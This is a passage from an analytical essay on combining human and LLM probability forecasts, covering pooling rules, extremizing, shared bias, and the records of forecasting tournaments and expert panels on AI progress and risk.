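- If the model starts from the market price, it doubles the odds and reports 46%. That is already the right answer. Averaging it with the market gives 38%, which throws away half of the new evidence, and multiplying the odds gives 27%, which counts the market twice.
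- If the model never sees the price and starts from 50%, it reports 67%. Multiplying its odds by the market's then gives the right answer, 46%.

The model's two forecasts look very different, although they are based on the same discovery. An organiser who doesn't know what the model has read can't tell how to combine either forecast with the market's.

In the extreme case, the model just repeats the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection to ForecastBench's market questions, citing the Forecasting Research Institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the concern is reasonable. Pooling a market's forecast with those of ten models that copy it would count the same opinion eleven times. Metaculus avoids the problem in FutureEval by hiding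 the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

Human forecasters can also copy models, as people start to consult chatbots. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts LLMs later gave, but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and far more people use LLMs now. An organiser who wants human forecasts as separate evidence should ask participants whether they used an LLM.

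Showing a model the human forecast is still useful when accuracy is all that matters. Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that it improved LLMs' accuracy by 17% to 28%. To get both an independent forecast and the benefit of the human one, the organiser can ask the model twice, first without the human forecast and then with it. The first answer goes into the pool, and the second shows how far the model would defer to the human forecast.

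Pooling can also do harm when one forecaster is much better than the other. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), humans and LLMs ranked new ventures by how well they would do. A combination of the best human and the best LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than Gemini's alone. The study used rankings rather than probabilities, but the lesson, as with the 274 bots, is that including a weaker forecaster helps only if it adds information the stronger one lacks.

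The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving each agent different evidence to read also prevented herding. An organiser can choose what each AI agent reads, whereas human experts choose their own reading.

### From short questions to AI timelines and risk

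Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. The 322 markets all closed in April or May 2025, and the spring FutureEval questions resolved between January and May 2026. Search helped in these tests, which suggests that much of the systems' skill lies in finding and reading recent news well, but recent news provides little evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

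The corrections carry over even less well. Multiplying the log odds by 1.73 turns a forecast of 2% into 0.12%. On an ordinary question that resolves "no", this improves the Brier score by only 0.0004, so even a large benchmark can barely test whether the change is justified. For AI risk the change matters much more, because 0.12% is the sceptics' median and 2% is about 17 times higher. A model's forecast of 2% might reflect a habit of hedging, or it might be the model's actual estimate. Aitchison and colleagues' pool has the reverse problem, because it raises every forecast below 5% to 5% to protect the log score. This is sensible for tournament questions, but it would erase the differences between forecasters who all think a catastrophe is unlikely.

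Risk estimates also depend on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if transformative AI arrives by 2040. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Specialists he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

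If that improves, models could remove a practical obstacle to pooling. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a human panel about, but Alexander points out that an AI forecaster could estimate them all at a somewhat higher cost. The organiser could then pool complete sets of probabilities instead of pooling each step separately, and so keep each forecaster's views on arrival and danger together.

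Pooling models currently helps least with forecasts about AI itself. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single 5% event is weak evidence, and some of the experts he consulted don't think forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. But if they do, humans and models share the bias, so pooling their forecasts won't remove it.

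An organiser could correct for this by recalibrating on AI questions alone, which would raise the forecasts of fast progress. This assumes that the underestimates of the last two years will continue, and it would overshoot if forecasters have already learned from them. It also wouldn't show how to adjust forecasts of risk, because expecting faster progress doesn't settle how dangerous the resulting systems will be.

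Human opinion can also contaminate model forecasts, though less visibly. A model's training data can't include the outcome of a question about 2100, but it probably includes much of what people have written about it, such as published surveys and the arguments of both camps. If so, a model's forecast of existential catastrophe partly repeats the views of the humans already on the panel, and forecasts from different models draw on much the same literature.

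How the organiser counts AI models' forecasts can change the pooled forecast considerably. Suppose a model's forecast of the risk is 5%, and the organiser pools it with the two camps' medians of 20% and 0.12%.

| Forecasts in the pool, equally weighted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| The two camps | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| The two camps and one model | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| The two camps and ten runs of that model | 5.8% | 4.2% |

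As more runs are added, the results of both rules move towards the model's 5% and become reassuringly close to each other, even though the last nine runs added no evidence. The organiser should average each model's runs first, then average across models, and weight the result by how much it adds to the human forecasts. For questions about long-run AI risk, it should probably count for no more than one well-read panellist.

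## What forecasting tournaments on AI progress and risk found

Enough forecasts about AI have now resolved that we can compare groups of forecasters with each other, and pooled forecasts with individual ones. Most of the evidence comes from a tournament held in 2022 and a panel that began in 2025, both run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They answered 172 questions in four stages of forecasting and discussion. Some questions were about the next two or three years, and others were about the year 2100. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

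The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' figure more than quadrupled when they assumed AI able to transform the economy would exist by 2070, so part of the gap came from doubts about whether such AI would arrive. The arithmetic mean of the two medians is 1.7% and the geometric pool is 1.1%. The two rules differ much less here than in the later adversarial collaboration, whose organisers chose participants for their disagreement.

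Pooling rules could differ far more within one group. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, but in the first stage one superforecaster answered 21.9% and the lowest recorded answer was 0. With about 80 answers, the 21.9% alone puts the mean above 0.2%, more than 2,000 times that median. The geometric pool would be zero if any answer were truly zero.

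By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

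The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. If scores follow a bell curve, that is equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. This gain was over five times as large as the difference between experts and superforecasters. Because the comparison is only between the median and individuals, it supports pooling in general, but not the median over other pooling rules.

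Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The pooled median didn't beat trend extrapolation either, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited the simple methods. Still, extending a trend takes little effort, and an organiser who pays for a panel should at least check its answers against a trend forecast.

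The tournament also found that short-run accuracy can't so far settle disagreements about long-run risk. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so weighting participants by short-run accuracy would have left the pooled risk roughly unchanged. Good judgement could still matter for long-run risk, because 38 questions measure each person's skill with random error, which weakens any correlation, and only some of the questions concerned AI.

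Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. The participants who did best on it also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk, so weighting forecasts by these scores would have lowered the pooled risk estimate, although no event had yet shown that those participants were right.

### Four surprises about AI

The forecasters clearly underestimated AI progress. Three of the resolved questions were about AI performance on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The next table lists the probabilities each group gave to what happened, and the results of pooling them as if each were the answer to a yes/no question.

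| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pool | Geometric pool extremized by 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 4.1% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% | 30.6% | 19.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Average log score | −2.60 | −1.55 | −1.94 | −2.05 | −3.32 |

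For the Olympiad, the two groups' odds were 0.0235 and 0.0941. Their geometric mean is 0.0471, which is a probability of 4.5%. Raising this mean to the power 1.73 gives a probability of 0.5%, well below either group's forecast. The log scores on this question alone are −2.91 for the arithmetic mean, −3.10 for the geometric pool and −5.29 for the extremized pool.

The ranking followed from the questions resolving yes, so it doesn't show that organisers should average probabilities and never extremize. The arithmetic mean of two forecasts is always higher than their geometric pool if the forecasts differ and add up to less than 100%, and extremizing always lowers a pool that is below 50%. When an event with low forecasts happens, the rule that gives the highest probability scores best. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% to all four questions would have averaged −0.69, better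 than every column in the table.

If AI had not won the gold medal, the order would have been reversed, with scores of −0.056, −0.046 and −0.005. The arithmetic mean gains 0.193 over the geometric pool when such an event happens and loses 0.010 when it doesn't, so it is the better rule if events with forecasts like these happen more than about 5% of the time. To estimate that rate, an organiser would need every question with similar forecasts, including those where the event didn't happen. They would need about 2,000 independent questions to tell a true rate of 5.5% from one of 4.5% with reasonable confidence, although 100 would usually be enough to tell 5% from 0.5%.

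Because the Olympiad question asked for a date, it could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. A similar question about a milestone that AI hadn't reached would still have been open, so it couldn't have counted in the forecasters' favour.

The four outcomes are also not independent. All of them depended on how fast language models improved, and one research result could change several forecasts. In July 2022, a model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023) notes in *AI forecasting two years in* that the superforecasters' first-stage forecasts had missed this result. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, only slightly above Minerva's score.

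The experts' better scores on these questions are also weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because experts were again more optimistic about technology than superforecasters on clean energy, and there their optimism made them less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

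### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025, so it can show how opinions change, which a single tournament can't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys, which drew answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Each survey has five or six questions with detailed rules for deciding the answer, and the organisers pay prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes.

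The panel weights its experts to make the sample representative, regardless of their accuracy. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to bring these and other shares closer to those of the invited group, and gave the four professions equal weight, but their main conclusions didn't change.

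The panel's researchers use different pooling rules for different questions. Most headline figures are medians. When experts divide 100% among several scenarios, the researchers report means, because medians might not add up to 100%. For quantities, each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The researchers fit a distribution to each expert's answers and average the distributions, which is linear pooling.

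For one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. The median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9% and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%, a range of 19 percentage points. The middle half of the linear pool runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, a range of 27 points. The linear pool is wider because it includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the linear pool may not be the most accurate way to combine the forecasts, citing Ranjan and Gneiting's proof that averages of calibrated forecasts are miscalibrated.

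Across all the questions on which experts gave ranges, the researchers also found that 49% of the pool's variance came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities would discard most or all of the variance from disagreement, narrowing the pool's standard deviation by about 30%.

Disagreement between experts matters more at longer horizons. For the share of work hours, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030, and disagreement accounted for 35% and 47% of the variance, respectively. A typical expert's own standard deviation for 2030 was therefore about 16 points, so a reader who consulted only one expert would underestimate the uncertainty.

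### When a predicted vote isn't a probability

In one of the most quoted questions from the panel's first report, the survey asked experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario for AI progress was the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The report originally presented these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario, and the institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error.

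Predicted shares and probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose one expert is sure that 45% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that the rest will split evenly between the other two. Another thinks it equally likely that 90% will choose it or that nobody will. Both should answer 45%, but the first is certain that the rapid scenario will be the most popular choice and the second gives that a 50% chance, so readers can't recover either probability from the answer.

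The wording also affects how forecasts should be pooled. Averaging several expected shares gives a sensible expected share, but extremizing that average makes no sense, because an expected share of 23% isn't a cautious forecast that the true share will be zero. The question differs from the original headline in a second way, because a scenario can be the closest of three descriptions without having come true.

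### How the panel has changed its mind

In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The term was defined as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

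The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, assuming arrival this century, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A single person who gave these answers and the panel's median 80% chance of arrival this century would have a median date in the late 2050s without that assumption. This is only a rough guide to the panel's view, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

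The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On its scale, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some questions. For example, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Superforecasters' expectations have already shifted since 2022, so an organiser who adjusts their forecasts toward faster progress to correct for their record that year could overcorrect.

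### How its forecasts have done so far

Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard section of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The section had only 15 problems, so 33% means solving five of them, a smaller jump than the percentage suggests.

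| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 (experts) | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026 |

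The outcomes come from Todd, who is on the panel. He forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts, and AI came close to that score more than three years early.

A comparison made in 2026 can reveal long-range forecasts that were too low, but hardly any that were too high. If a forecaster expects a score of 75% in 2030 and AI reaches it in 2026, the mistake is visible at once. If another expects 95% in 2030 and AI stalls at 80%, nobody will know until 2030. Questions about a date that has already passed avoid this problem. On one such question, about the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025, most panellists expected 4% and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss.

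The panel also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably drawn level by July 2026, only months after it published those forecasts. However, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many superforecasters gave early dates because they thought the test favoured AI. The test includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, and so many systems compete that one may pass the mark by luck. Pooling the dates hides this reasoning, because two people can give the same year while disagreeing about whether AI will really be the better forecaster.

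### Comparing groups outside the panel

Other people have scored AI forecasts by group, with results that depend on who took part. Steinhardt compared forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He ranked the Metaculus community about level with himself, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and the forecasting platform Hypermind. The tournament had no question for 2023, when he made the comparison, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 against newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Steinhardt warns that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better than other experts. His informal conversations with experts a year earlier had given him the opposite impression of them.

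In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that readers could have done well by expecting in six to 18 months what the leaders expected within six months. The ranking is plausible, but Todd chose the forecasts, and the groups didn't all answer the same questions. Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their public statements, so their accuracy can't be scored in the same way as a panel's. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

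The best evidence that forecasters do not uniformly underestimate AI progress comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
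|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of this group thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, so their forecasts don't represent AI experts in general. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was lower than the 24% that o3 scored in December 2024. The accurate overall median of 40% is due largely to people who answered afterward.

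The survey also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of its models' potential danger. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise. This result bears more directly on the dispute about catastrophe than a benchmark score does, but it is only one event, and events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

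People who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate on short-run questions as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, too, the two sides of a long-run disagreement had similar short-run accuracy. One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter.

### Errors that everyone makes

Suppose each forecast equals the truth plus a shared bias b plus an individual error, and that the individual errors are independent with variance σ². The mean of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

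b² + σ²/n.

With a shared bias of b = 1 and independent errors with a standard deviation of σ = 2, the expected squared error is 5 for one forecaster, 1.4 for ten and 1.04 for a hundred. Adding more forecasters can't bring it below 1. Unequal weights don't lower this limit, because any weights that add up to 1 pass the full bias on to the pool. The same calculation applies to geometric pooling if the errors are in log odds. Extremizing then increases the error whenever the pooled forecast is below 50% and already too low.

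The revenue question in the AI Digest survey shows how a shared bias can arise. The survey gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. On a ratio scale, the outdated figure could explain nearly half of the shortfall. Epoch AI attributes most of the rest to revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

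The expert panel had a similar problem. Its question about work hours gave respondents a baseline of 2%, but the study behind that number later revised its estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Recruiting more respondents would not have corrected either questionnaire, while checking the baseline would have taken less work and been more useful.

Forecasters can also share an error without anyone having reasoned badly. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the earlier, slower one, so he often forecast something halfway between. That is sensible if both trends are equally likely, but once the faster trend continued, all such forecasts were too low. Because these misses had the same cause, ten of them are closer to one piece of evidence of bias than to ten.

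To correct for a shared bias, an organiser needs to know its direction, which varies with the subject, and whether it will last. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Raising all of their AI forecasts would have improved some and worsened others.

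The subject of a forecast matters even more for AI risk, which depends on governments, companies and public opinion as well as on what AI can do. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts were mostly right, but its forecasts about politics and culture mostly weren't. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots and AI agents by extending technical trends, and there is no comparable trend for how a government will respond to a dangerous model. If forecasters underestimate both the speed of AI progress and the strength of the response to it, the first error makes their estimates of catastrophe too low and the second makes them too high, and nobody has yet measured which error is larger.
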